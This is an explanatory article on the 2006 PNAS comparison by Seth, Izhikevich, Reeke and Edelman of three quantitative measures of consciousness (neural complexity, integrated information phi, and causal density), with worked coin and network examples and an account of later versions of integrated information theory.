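# Seth, Izhikevich, Reeke and Edelman's 2006 comparison of quantitative measures of consciousness

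## What did the 2006 paper want to measure, and what did it ask of a measure?

People lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma, and regain it on waking. Since the 1990s neuroscientists have proposed several quantitative measures of the brain activity behind that difference. Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues (2006), in *Theories and measures of consciousness*, compared three of them: neural complexity, information integration (Φ, or phi) and causal density. They found that no single measure fully captures the complexity of the neural systems underlying consciousness, and that all three have practical limitations. They recommended looking for better measures and using them in combination. They also expected that some aspects of consciousness could not be quantified at all, so they concluded that a satisfactory theory would probably need qualitative elements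 as well.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2006. Its senior figure was Gerald Edelman, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for his work on antibodies and directed The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. Anil Seth joined the institute in 2001 with a new PhD, and he calls Edelman "my mentor" in an obituary, *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014). Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician who models networks of neurons, worked there too. George Reeke headed the Laboratory of Biological Modeling at Rockefeller University in New York. The group had a stake in two of the three measures it compared, since Edelman had helped to devise neural complexity in 1994 and Seth had developed causal density. The third, phi, came from Giulio Tononi, Edelman's former collaborator. The group found fault with all three.

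### Level and content

Measuring how conscious a patient is differs from measuring what the patient is conscious of. *Measuring consciousness*, a 2008 review by Seth, Dienes and colleagues, defines conscious level as a property of a whole organism, ranging from total unconsciousness (coma, death) to vivid wakefulness. A dreamer has some conscious level, which falls in dreamless sleep. Conscious content is what someone experiences at a given moment, such as redness, warmth or a belief they have in mind. The two are not independent, because any conscious level above zero comes with some content.

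Methods that measure the level of consciousness well often measure its content badly, and vice versa. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a set of behavioural tests that doctors use to grade coma after brain injury, measures level well but doesn't measure content at all. A person's own introspective report is very sensitive to content but a poor guide to level. The 2008 review rates all three complexity measures as highly sensitive to level, but only in principle. Nobody had yet shown this for neural complexity or phi, and the evidence for causal density was the reviewers' own unpublished work. The three are mainly candidates for measuring level, since their ratings for content are weaker. Neural complexity has low sensitivity to content, phi can measure some of it in principle, and causal density's sensitivity is an open question.

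### Why integration and differentiation together

Sarasso, Casali and colleagues note in *Consciousness and complexity* (2021) that the brain's overall metabolic rate falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia but rises in a generalised seizure, when patients also lose consciousness. The total amount of brain activity is therefore not a reliable measure of the level of consciousness. Edelman, Tononi and their collaborators looked instead at how the activity is organised, seeking two properties together: differentiation, a system's ability to enter many different states, and integration, the degree to which its parts depend on one another and act as a whole.

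*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) gives the clearest argument for wanting both, a thought experiment stated in terms of entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about which state something will be in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 1 bit, while a fair die has six and an entropy of about 2.59 bits. A loaded die has less entropy than a fair one because its result is easier to guess.

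In Tononi's thought experiment, a person watches a blank screen switch on and off and says "light" or "dark". Beside the person, a photodiode, a simple light-sensitive device, beeps when the screen lights up. Both are right every time. The diode has two states, so its beep carries 1 bit. The person who sees the light enters one of an enormous number of possible states, because any frame from any film would have looked different. Seeing plain light rules out all those alternatives, even if the person never thinks of them. In his view, this difference in the number of possible states distinguishes the person from the diode.

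A large repertoire is not enough for consciousness, however. Tononi illustrates this with a second device, an idealised digital camera whose sensor is made of a million such diodes. Together they have 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, and the camera too would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Hardly anyone would call it conscious. Its diodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces. The viewer, by contrast, cannot see the colours in a scene apart from the shapes, or the left half of the visual field apart from the right. When surgeons cut the connections between the two hemispheres, they do divide the repertoire, and Tononi interprets the result as two separate subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire.

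Entropy alone is blind to this. A million separate diodes and a single unified system with 2^1,000,000 equally likely states have the same entropy. What tells them apart is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Here H(AB) is the joint entropy of the two parts. If two fair coins always match, each has 1 bit of entropy by itself, but the pair has only two possible outcomes, both heads or both tails, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, which means that seeing one coin tells you the other. Two unconnected coins have four possible outcomes, so their joint entropy is 2 bits and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

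Covariance is a cruder gauge of the same kind of dependence. One takes each quantity's departure from its own average, multiplies the two departures together, and averages the products. With heads scored as +1 and tails as −1, the coins come out like this:

| Two fair coins | Joint entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Match three times in four | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
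| Always match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Covariance measures only the linear relationship between two quantities. If x is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability and y is its square, x completely determines y and their mutual information is about 0.92 bits, yet their covariance is zero. Covariance matters here because researchers can estimate it easily from recordings, and because they can calculate entropies from covariances alone when the signals have a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

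A system can also fail in the opposite way to the camera. A million coins that always match are as interdependent as coins can be, but the whole collection has only two states and 1 bit of entropy, no more than the single diode. A generalised seizure resembles this case. Block (2009), in *Comparing the major theories of consciousness*, counts it in the approach's favour that it accounts for the loss of consciousness in a seizure, when the number of possible states drops steeply. The 2006 comparison is about measuring dynamical complexity, which lies between the camera and the matching coins. A system has dynamical complexity when its activity is both differentiated and integrated.

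How much the camera example proves is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Neuroscience of Consciousness* include the objection that an array of diodes lacks many human capacities besides integration, so the example gives no special reason to pick integration as the missing one. Even if the example shows that integration is necessary for consciousness, that may not be informative, since breathing is also necessary for human consciousness and explains nothing about it. These objections seem right about the thought experiment, but later laboratory evidence supports the pairing better. Sarasso and colleagues collected 182 studies that applied various complexity-related measures to human brain signals. Every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence found the measures reliable. Complexity was high in wakefulness, in dreaming sleep and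 under the anaesthetic ketamine, after which people can report having had experiences. It was low in non-dreaming sleep, under other anaesthetics and in seizures. The reviewers counted people as conscious based on immediate or delayed reports, or on minimal but reliable behaviour, so the finding concerns the level of consciousness in humans and doesn't explain why the correlation holds.

### Edelman's theory and its rival

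Edelman had reached the same pair of properties from biology. His work on antibodies had shown him that the immune system copes with new invaders by producing a great variety of antibodies and then multiplying those that fit. From the late 1970s he applied the same idea to the brain in his theory of neuronal group selection. The theory holds that development and experience produce, strengthen, weaken and eliminate connections among groups of neurons, without outside instruction about which should survive. Seth quotes Edelman as saying that brains do not work with "logic and a clock".

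A brain that develops this way has no central program to coordinate its parts. Edelman proposed that they are coordinated by reentry, which Edelman and Gally define in *Reentry* (2013) as a continuing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal nerve fibres that link two or more brain areas. In 1998 Tononi and Edelman proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, which combines the integration produced by reentry with the differentiation that comes from the variety of neuronal groups. It holds that consciousness depends on activity in a cluster of neuronal groups in the cortex and the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain with dense connections to the cortex) that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. This cluster, the dynamic core, is highly differentiated. A neuronal group may belong to it at one moment and drop out at the next, so on this view no fixed region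 is the seat of consciousness.

Tononi's 2004 theory, now known as integrated information theory, developed from this shared work, and Block cites the 1998 article as its source. But Tononi made the much stronger claim that consciousness *is* a system's capacity to integrate information, and that phi, the information a system can integrate across its weakest division, is the quantity of consciousness available to it. He also proposed that the pattern of informational relations among the system's elements determines the quality of the experience. He concluded that consciousness is a fundamental quantity that comes in degrees, that infants and animals have it, and that engineers should be able to build conscious artefacts.

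The inventors of neural complexity and causal density offered them as descriptions of the neural activity that accompanies consciousness, and nobody had claimed that either one was the amount of consciousness itself. A rough description can still be useful, but a number that is supposed to *be* the amount of consciousness has to be right for every system it applies to, including contrived ones.

### What numbers leave out

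Seth, Izhikevich, Reeke and Gerald Edelman thought that dynamical complexity covered only part of what a theory of consciousness has to explain. *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, an earlier article by Seth, Baars and David Edelman, started from basic brain evidence that human consciousness involves widespread, fairly fast, low-amplitude interactions in the cortex and thalamus, driven by current tasks and conditions. It then added more than a dozen further properties. The 2006 framework, which Seth and Gerald Edelman later restated in a separate article, lists thirteen features. Six of them are at least partly open to measurement. The 2006 paper left the other seven, including subjectivity and reportability, to qualitative analysis.

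Reportability is a surprising member of the second group, since accurate report is the standard behavioural test of human consciousness and any new measure is checked against it. A measure may match people's reports in every condition tested and still not explain why conscious experiences are reportable at all.

When the paper came out, Reeke explained its argument to a general audience in Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*. He compares measuring consciousness by one number to measuring an economy by its gross domestic product alone, which may give the economy's size but misses vast numbers of details. He thinks no number can capture the feeling of being a person, or of past, present and future. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that a single measure can be useful alongside others. Economists still use GDP together with employment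 and prices, and the 2006 paper likewise recommends combining several measures.

Reeke also objects to treating the brain as a computer. He says the brain is "not programmed by anybody" and has to work out what signals mean by interacting with the world, creating new information as it does so. This is Edelman's theory in brief. It does not follow from the comparison of the three measures, and a reader can accept the paper's conclusions about phi without it.

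### Three demands on a measure

Edelman's theory does shape the standards by which the paper judges its candidates. Seth and Edelman give three in their restatement.

Seth, Izhikevich, Reeke and Edelman understand consciousness as something that goes on in a brain, not something the brain merely could do, so a measure should reflect a process rather than a capacity. Suppose, for example, that coin B always copies coin A, but A always shows heads when the system runs normally. An observer who only watches is measuring the process, and finds no mutual information because neither coin's state is uncertain. An experimenter who flips A at random is measuring the capacity, and finds 1 bit of mutual information because B follows every time.

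Phi by design falls on the experimenter's side of this distinction, so the criterion counts against it before anyone calculates its value. Tononi's answer is that if seeing light is informative because of what it excludes, then the alternatives matter even when they never occur, and someone who stares at an unchanging wall is no less conscious for passing through few states. The two sides disagree about what consciousness is, and the criterion reflects Edelman's view without settling the disagreement.

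A measure must also reflect causal interactions, both within the system and between the system and its body and environment. Mutual information alone cannot do this. The two matching coins share 1 bit whether A drives B, B drives A or a hidden mechanism turns both, and an account of how brain areas act on one another has to distinguish those cases. The reference to body and environment comes from the selection theory, in which neural activity gets its significance from an animal's interactions with the world. Tononi, by contrast, sets up his calculation for a system cut off from outside input, which he likens to a dreaming brain. Dreams are awkward for Edelman's side because a dreaming brain is conscious with little outside input. One can reply that a lifetime of contact with the world has shaped that brain, but a measure of present interactions would not detect this history.

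The last requirement is that people can compute the measure for large systems, because they can't test it on a sleeping or anaesthetised brain if it is computable only for very small networks. Several of the calculations require dividing a system in two in every possible way, and a system of n elements has 2^(n−1) − 1 such divisions. Ten elements have 511, thirty have more than 536 million, and a hundred have about 6 × 10²⁹. The human cortex has billions of neurons.

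## How do the three measures work, and what does each one miss?

### Neural complexity

Neural complexity is the oldest of the three measures. Tononi, Edelman and Olaf Sporns introduced it in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994) to describe how local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates differ in anatomy and physiology but act together during perception and behaviour. They wanted a number that would be high when small groups of elements are nearly independent of one another and large groups are not.

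To calculate it, one splits a system of n elements into a subset and everything else, and works out the mutual information between the two. One does this for every subset of the same size and takes the average, then adds up the averages for all sizes from one element to half the system:

CN(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

Here Xₖ is a subset of k elements, X − Xₖ is the rest of the system, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of that size. Four fair coins are enough to show how the sum behaves:

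| Four fair coins | One coin against three, average (bits) | Two against two, average (bits) | CN (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four match | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate matching pairs | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Coin 4 copies coin 1, and coin 3 shows heads only if coins 1 and 2 match | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

The value is highest for the coins that are all linked by rules but can still take several states. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* calls the measure TSE complexity, a newer name taken from its inventors' initials, and describes the general pattern as an inverted U, with low values when all elements are independent or all are synchronised and the highest values in between.

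The third row of the table shows a weakness of neural complexity. The two pairs are independent of each other, so they form two separate systems, yet together they score higher than four coins that all match. Neural complexity is an average over many ways of dividing the system, so one division into independent halves hardly lowers it.

Brain recordings are continuous signals, and it takes a great deal of data to estimate their entropies directly. If the signals have a joint Gaussian distribution, covariances are enough:

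H(X) = ½ ln((2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)|)

COV(X) is the grid of covariances between all pairs of elements, with each element's variance on the diagonal. The bars denote its determinant, which for two signals is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance. If the variances stay fixed, a stronger correlation between the two signals makes the determinant smaller and their joint entropy lower. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the entropy is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

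The shortcut makes each division cheap but does nothing about the number of divisions. The cost of the full measure grows exponentially with the size of the system, according to *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, which offers an approximation whose cost grows only polynomially and which is accurate when the elements influence one another weakly. Tononi, Edelman and Sporns had already proposed a simpler one in 1998, which compares each single element with all the others:

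C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about element i for someone who knows the states of all the rest. For 32 elements this takes 32 comparisons instead of more than two billion. But it leaves out every division into larger groups, so C doesn't distinguish the two separate pairs of coins from the four coins in the last row, and is 2 bits for both.

High neural complexity also goes with a particular kind of wiring. *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (2010) derives an approximation in which the measure depends most on reciprocal connections, where two elements send signals to each other, then on loops of three elements, and progressively less on longer loops. This suits Edelman's theory, in which reentry over reciprocal fibres coordinates neural activity. Published values from the early simulations need some care, however, because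 Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, report that the original papers made an error when deriving covariances from their model networks. Later work corrected it.

### Phi

Tononi and Sporns set out the procedure for phi in 2003, in *Measuring information integration*, and Tononi built his theory on it the following year. Neural complexity comes from observing a system, whereas phi comes from interfering with it. Phi also depends on the system's weakest division, not on an average over all of them. The procedure runs as follows:

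1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A's elements with independent noise of maximum entropy, so that A sends B every possible combination of signals.
3. Calculate the mutual information between this noise and B's response. This is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). It includes effects that reach B indirectly, through other elements.
4. Inject noise into B in the same way, measure the response of A, and add the two results: EI(A↔B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
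5. Do this for every possible division. Divide each total by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller, and find the division with the lowest result. This is the minimum information bipartition.
6. Take the original total for that division, before the normalisation in step 5. That figure is Φ.

Since noise has replaced A's outputs, B cannot affect them, so any mutual information in step 3 must come from A's influence on B. For four coins that copy one another in two separate pairs, Φ is 0 because noise in one pair has no effect on the other. Φ therefore detects the separation between the pairs, which neural complexity obscures by averaging over different ways of dividing the system.

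Step 5 normalises because small parts cannot carry much information. In a system of eight two-state elements, a division between one element and the other seven can carry at most 1 bit in each direction, while a division into two groups of four can carry up to 4 bits each way. Without normalisation, the weakest division would nearly always separate a single element from the rest, and phi would be trivially small.

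But choosing the division by its normalised value and reporting its total in bits means that stronger connections can, oddly, produce a lower Φ. Suppose that the division into one and seven carries 1.6 bits in total, and the division into four and four carries 6.3. Their normalised values are 1.6 and 1.575, so the even division counts as the weakest and Φ is 6.3 bits. If slightly stronger connections between the two halves raise the even division's total to 6.5 bits and leave the other unchanged, the even division's normalised value rises to 1.625. The uneven division is then the weakest, and Φ drops from 6.3 bits to 1.6.

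Barrett and Seth found the same problem in simulations with a later version of phi that keeps this step. In one network of eight elements, two divisions had nearly equal normalised values, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but their unnormalised values were 0.1266 and 0.0966. Estimates from simulated recordings fell near one unnormalised value or the other. Six of ten runs came close to the true value with 3,000 data points, but only four of ten did with 10,000. Such jumps are a serious problem for a number that is supposed to be the amount of consciousness.

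Using the weakest division creates another difficulty, because adding one unconnected element to any system reduces the phi of the whole to zero. Tononi therefore calculates phi for every subset as well. A complex is a subset with phi above zero that does not lie inside a larger subset with higher phi, and the complex with the highest phi is the main complex. In one of his simulations, a network had three modules of eight strongly connected elements, and each module formed a complex of 20 bits. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it has little effect on consciousness. Tononi similarly attributes this to its organisation into patches that interact very little. When he searched for the connections that gave the highest phi, he found networks in which every element had a different pattern of connections and could be reached from every other. At least in models,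 then, phi reflects both differentiation and integration.

The search requires a lot of computation, and the amount grows rapidly with the size of the network. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns examined every division of every subset of a network of eight elements. The whole network has 127 divisions, and the subsets bring the total to 3,025, each of which needs noise in both directions. With 32 elements, the whole network has 2,147,483,647 divisions, and the subsets bring the total to about 927 trillion.

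To measure phi in a living brain, an experimenter would have to replace the outputs of any chosen group of neurons with noise, restore them, and move on to the next group. A faster computer would not help with this, and Barrett and Seth consider the procedure infeasible except in trivial systems and simulations. Later versions have not solved the practical problem. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system.

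### Causal density

Causal density needs no interference. Seth developed it in 2005 from a method that the economist Clive Granger had published in 1969. Granger reasoned that if one signal influences another, its past should help to predict the other's future. To test whether x2 influences x1, one first predicts x1 from its own past and the past of all the other recorded signals except x2, and notes the variance of the prediction errors. One then adds the past of x2 and predicts again. If the errors shrink by more than chance would explain, x2 is said to Granger-cause x1. The strength of the effect is

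F(2→1) = ln(error variance without x2 / error variance with x2)

Causal density is the share of possible links that pass the test:

cd = α / (n(n − 1))

where α is the number of statistically significant links and n(n − 1) is the number of possible ones, counting each direction separately. It is zero for the camera, whose diodes do not help to predict one another. It is also zero for elements that move in perfect lockstep, because the past of each one already contains everything that the others could add. A high value requires elements that affect one another and still behave differently.

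Counting links ignores their strength, so there is also a weighted version. In 2006, Seth, Izhikevich, Reeke and Edelman calculated the strength of each significant link from the logarithm of its F statistic, a standard measure of how much an extra predictor improves a model, and added the strengths together. A few very strong links can dominate this sum. More recent work, such as *Emergence of the Affect from the Variation in the Whole-Brain Flow*, defines the measure as the average of F over all ordered pairs.

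Causal density requires far less computation than the other two measures, with 56 links to test for eight elements and 992 for 32. But at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of those 992 links would appear significant even if none existed, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests. They also have to decide how many past samples of each signal to use. The study just named used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. One standard criterion gave 12 past samples for every participant, while another gave fewer than six on average, and the number varied between recordings. With 32 signals and 12 past samples of each, a model needs 384 coefficients to predict a single signal.

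The data must also be stationary, meaning their statistical properties do not change over time. Neural complexity has the same requirement when it is calculated from recordings. Brain activity is often not stationary, and Barrett and Seth mention the usual remedies: removing slow trends, analysing the change from each sample to the next, or cutting the recording into short windows. Short windows leave less data for fitting the many coefficients.

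Even with unlimited data, causal density can misidentify what affects what. If an unrecorded source drives x2 first and x1 a moment later, the past of x2 will help predict x1 although neither affects the other. An experimenter who injected noise into x2, as the procedure for phi requires, would discover this because x1 would not respond. Researchers usually calculate Granger causality with linear models, so it can also miss a purely nonlinear influence, just as covariance misses the dependence of x² on x.

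Causal density shares neural complexity's difficulty with systems made of disconnected parts, and can score such a system higher than a connected one. Eight elements in a ring, each linked in both directions to its two neighbours, have 16 of the 56 possible links and a causal density of 0.29. Two separate groups of four, with every possible link inside each group and none between them, have 24 links and a causal density of 0.43.

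### One system, three answers

A system of two signals is small enough to work through by hand with all three measures. Let x2 be pure Gaussian noise with variance 1, new at every moment. Let x1 be half of what x2 was one step earlier, plus independent noise of its own with variance 1:

x1(t) = 0.5·x2(t−1) + noise

The influence goes only from x2 to x1, with a delay of one step. The variance of x1 is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25.

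Neural complexity uses only values taken at the same instant. The present value of x1 depends on the previous value of x2, but successive values of x2 are unrelated, so the covariance between x1 and x2 is 0. The determinant is then 1.25 × 1, and the mutual information is ½ ln(1.25 × 1 / 1.25) = 0. Neural complexity is therefore 0 even though x2 affects x1. This is an extreme case, because most real signals change gradually. If x2 carried over half of its previous value at each step, the two signals would correlate at the same instant and neural complexity would be about 0.032 nats. Even then, it would not show which signal drives the other.

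For phi, two elements can be divided in only one way. If Gaussian noise with variance 1 is injected into the output of x2, the response of x1 one step later has variance 1.25, of which 1 comes from x1's own noise. The effective information from x2 to x1 is therefore ½ ln(1.25/1), or about 0.112 nats. Noise injected into x1 doesn't affect x2, so the other direction adds 0 and Φ is 0.112 nats. But the variance of the injected noise was an arbitrary choice. The procedure calls for maximum-entropy noise, and Barrett and Seth explain that no unique maximum-entropy distribution exists for a variable that can take any real value. With noise of variance 4, Φ for the same system would be ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats.

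To calculate causal density, we first predict x1 from its own past, which doesn't help, so the error variance is 1.25. Adding the past of x2 reduces it to 1, so F(2→1) = ln 1.25, or about 0.223. Nothing helps predict x2, so F(1→2) = 0. With enough data to detect the link from x2 to x1, one of the two possible links is significant, so cd = 0.5. The weighted version averages F over both directions, giving 0.223/2, or about 0.112.

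This matches phi only because x2 already behaves like the noise the experimenter injected. If x2 fell silent, causal density would drop to 0, while phi would stay at 0.112 because the connection would remain. The strength of the connection affects the two versions of causal density differently. If the factor were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a long enough recording would still show one significant link, so cd would stay at 0.5, but the weighted version would fall to about 0.001.

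| | Neural complexity | Phi (2004) | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the example | 0 | 0.112 nats | 0.5 (weighted: 0.112) |
| Direction of influence | Not measured | Measured each way, then added together | Tested separately for each link |
| Time lags | None, same instant only | Depends on the delay allowed for the response | Up to the chosen number of past samples |
| Process or capacity | Process | Capacity | Process |
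| Cost for 32 elements | 2,147,483,647 divisions, or 32 in the simplest approximation | 2,147,483,647 divisions, about 927 trillion with all subsets | 992 links |
| Stationary data | Needed | Not needed, but requires controlled interference | Needed |

Of the three, causal density comes closest to what Edelman's group wanted, because it reflects a process, accounts for direction and is feasible to compute for recordings of moderate size. But it cannot replace phi's test of whether a system is integrated, or show what would happen if someone intervened. None of the three measures tracks a system as it learns. In Rockefeller University's account of the work, Reeke recommends studying development and learning as well as the static properties of networks, but data from a brain that is changing as it learns are the kind that violate stationarity.

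Because of limits like these, Seth and colleagues judged no single measure adequate and recommended combining them. Seth still holds a similar view of phi. The 2026 article by Barrett and colleagues, which he co-wrote, describes how a set of quantities might replace phi and characterise states of consciousness along several dimensions.

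## What did the authors prove against phi, and have later measures done better?

Seth, Izhikevich, Reeke and Edelman proved that a network of n neurons can have a Φ of n bits even though it always settles into one of two states. So Φ has no upper limit for networks of this kind, however simple their behaviour. Tononi had proposed Φ as the quantity of consciousness, so the result directly challenged his theory.

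### A simple network with a high phi

The network is of a type that John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of memory. Every neuron sends signals to every neuron, including itself. A neuron outputs +1 if its current value is zero or more, and −1 if it is negative. Its next value is a weighted sum of all the outputs, and the weights double from one neuron to the next:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σ 2ʲ f(xⱼ(t))

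Here xⱼ is the value of neuron j and f(xⱼ) is its output. With three neurons the weights are 2, 4 and 8. All three neurons receive the same sum, so they have the same value after one step. Neuron 3 determines whether that value is positive or negative, because 8 is more than 2 + 4. If neuron 3 starts positive, all three are positive after one step, and after two steps they reach 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 and stay there. If it starts negative, they all end at −14.

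To find Φ, we divide the network into neurons 1 and 2 on one side and neuron 3 on the other, and replace the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 with noise. If neuron 3 is positive, there are four possibilities:

| Noise from neuron 1 | Noise from neuron 2 | Next value of neuron 3 | Next output of neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 − 4 + 8 = 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 − 4 + 8 = 6 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 + 4 + 8 = 10 | +1 |
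| +1 | +1 | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | +1 |

Neuron 3 takes a different value for each pattern of noise, so its value carries 2 bits about neurons 1 and 2. In the other direction, noise from neuron 3 makes neurons 1 and 2 positive or negative, which adds 1 bit. The other two ways of dividing the network also give a total of 3 bits, so Φ is 3 bits. In a network of n neurons, any group of k neurons sends k bits to the rest and receives n − k bits back, so every division gives n bits. Smaller subsets have a lower Φ, so the whole network is a single complex by Tononi's definition.

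In the last column of the table, we describe each neuron by its output and ignore the value behind it. The network behaves exactly as before, because neurons affect one another only through their outputs. But neuron 3 outputs +1 whatever the noise from neurons 1 and 2, so those 2 bits disappear and Φ is just the 1 bit from neuron 3. Seth and colleagues proved that Φ can never exceed 2 bits under this description, however many neurons there are. A network of a thousand neurons therefore has a Φ of 1,000 bits or of no more than 2, depending on whether the researcher describes the neurons by their underlying values or by their outputs.

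Their second example is a pair of oscillators that influence each other so strongly that they are always at the same point in their cycle. If you know the position of one, you know the position of the other. If we divide the cycle into ten equal intervals, this gives 3.3 bits of information in each direction, so Φ is 6.6 bits. With a thousand intervals Φ is 19.9 bits, and it grows to infinity as the intervals shrink. A version of entropy for continuous quantities avoids the infinity, but it depends on the unit of measurement. For a cycle of one second, this entropy is 0 bits if we measure time in seconds, 10 bits in milliseconds and −5.9 bits in minutes.

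They also found that the 2004 definition did not consistently specify when the noise enters. If noise replaces a neuron's state at one moment, it cannot affect the other neurons until the next, so comparing the two sides at the same moment gives a Φ of zero for every system that changes in discrete steps. The theorem uses the more charitable reading, in which noise replaces the signal on its way between neurons.

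### How much the proof shows

Tononi's theory already had a rule for choosing between descriptions, which was to use the scale in space and time that gives the highest Φ. Seth and colleagues answered that nobody can apply this rule in practice if Φ has no upper limit. This objection does not apply to the three-neuron network, where the two descriptions give 3 bits and 1 bit, so the rule selects the first. But that answer is implausible, because it implies that a two-state switch becomes more conscious as it gains neurons. The objection is stronger for the oscillators, because finer intervals raise Φ without limit and there is no highest value.

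Physical limits weaken both examples. Each added neuron doubles the number of levels that the others must tell apart, so a network of 30 neurons needs more than a billion levels. Real neurons are noisy, and one that could distinguish only about a thousand levels would register the signals of about ten neurons, however large the network was. A little noise would also keep the oscillators from matching perfectly, so the information they share would be finite.

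Noise does not solve the problem of units, however, because the procedure for phi includes a normalisation step. With three oscillators, a unit that made the maximum entropy negative would make the procedure pick the strongest division instead of the weakest.

Seth and colleagues accepted that neural complexity and causal density, like phi, depend on the choice of variables and units. This matters less for these two measures than for phi, because neither is supposed to be the amount of consciousness.

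### Later versions of phi

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, replaced the 2004 procedure with one that gives a separate value for each state a system enters. They do not mention the Hopfield theorem, but their changes address most of it. The new procedure starts the system in every possible state with equal probability and finds which of those states could have led to the present one a step later. The more possibilities the present state rules out, the more information it carries. One example uses three connected AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Only one of the eight possible earlier states leads to 001, so that state carries 3 bits. Four of them lead to 000, which carries 1 bit. Integrated information is the information the whole system carries about its past beyond what its parts carry separately. The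 procedure also fixes when the disturbance happens and when its effect appears, which closes the gap in the 2004 definition.

Balduzzi and Tononi also count only an element's outputs as its states, which excludes the description that gave n bits. They calculate that phi averages at most 1 bit if every two-state element connects to all the elements, sends the same signal to each and follows the same rule. The network with doubling weights meets those conditions. In an ordinary Hopfield network of eight elements, they find that phi is lowest, around 0.3 bits, when the network has settled into a stable pattern. A network with wiring chosen to keep phi high reaches 2.9 bits.

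Elements with many possible outputs could bring the problem back, so Balduzzi and Tononi require researchers to break them down into simpler components. Suppose one unit copies another and each has 2ⁿ possible outputs. The pair seems to integrate n bits. But if each unit consists of n separate two-state parts, the system is n pairs with no connections between them, and the phi of the whole is zero. The difficulty is now choosing the elements, because Balduzzi and Tononi leave it to future work to determine when an element is indivisible.

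Phi can still grow without limit in simple systems. A square grid of XOR gates, which only compare their inputs, has as many bits of phi as it has gates along one side, so a million gates give 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi call such grids inefficient, but that will not satisfy anyone who doubts that even a very large grid would be conscious.

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, rebuilt the theory as IIT 3.0. This version accounts for a state's possible effects as well as its possible causes, and cuts the connections between parts in one direction at a time. It measures the difference between two probability distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The old rule about scale became a basic postulate called exclusion. Among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the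 highest phi is conscious, and the same applies to scales of space and time, so the theory depends even more on there being a highest value.

Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues presented IIT 4.0 in 2023, changing the measure of difference again and adding the relations between the causes and effects that different parts of a system specify. IIT 4.0 keeps the 2004 version's way of choosing the weakest division, so a small change in a system can still make the result jump. Both recent versions apply to elements that have a finite number of states and change in distinct steps, so someone still has to decide how to divide a continuous system such as the oscillators into states.

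### Measures for recorded signals

Barrett and Seth took a different route in 2011. They set aside what a system could do if disturbed, and measured how well its present state predicts its past during ordinary activity:

φ = I(past of whole; present of whole) − Σ I(past of part; present of the same part)

Here I is mutual information, and the measure is the value for the weakest division. If the signals are Gaussian, it can be computed from covariances alone, as neural complexity can. For other signals, they devised a version based on the errors of linear predictions. In nine small networks, that version gave about the same values when they replaced Gaussian noise with strongly skewed noise.

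This made phi a process measure, as Edelman's group had wanted, and let researchers apply it to recordings. Phi still depends on the choice of variables. Replacing two signals with their sum and their difference loses no information, but it gives the system different parts and may change its phi.

The formula can also give negative values. Suppose someone glues two coins together so that they always match, tosses them once and leaves them on a table. The pair's state a minute ago gives 1 bit of information about its state now. Each coin's earlier state also gives 1 bit about its own current state. Because this is the same bit for both coins, the formula subtracts it twice and gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit.

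By 2018, researchers had proposed several rival versions of phi for recorded signals. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared five of them and causal density on simulated networks, and found that no two agreed consistently. Their simplest test used two elements that influence each other and receive noise. As the noise reaching the two becomes more alike, they turn into copies of each other, and a good measure should fall to zero. Only three measures did so: causal density, a measure of synergy (information that the parts provide only in combination), and one based on how much harder it is to decode the past when the links between parts are ignored. Barrett and Seth's measure became negative, another grew without limit, and the last did not change.

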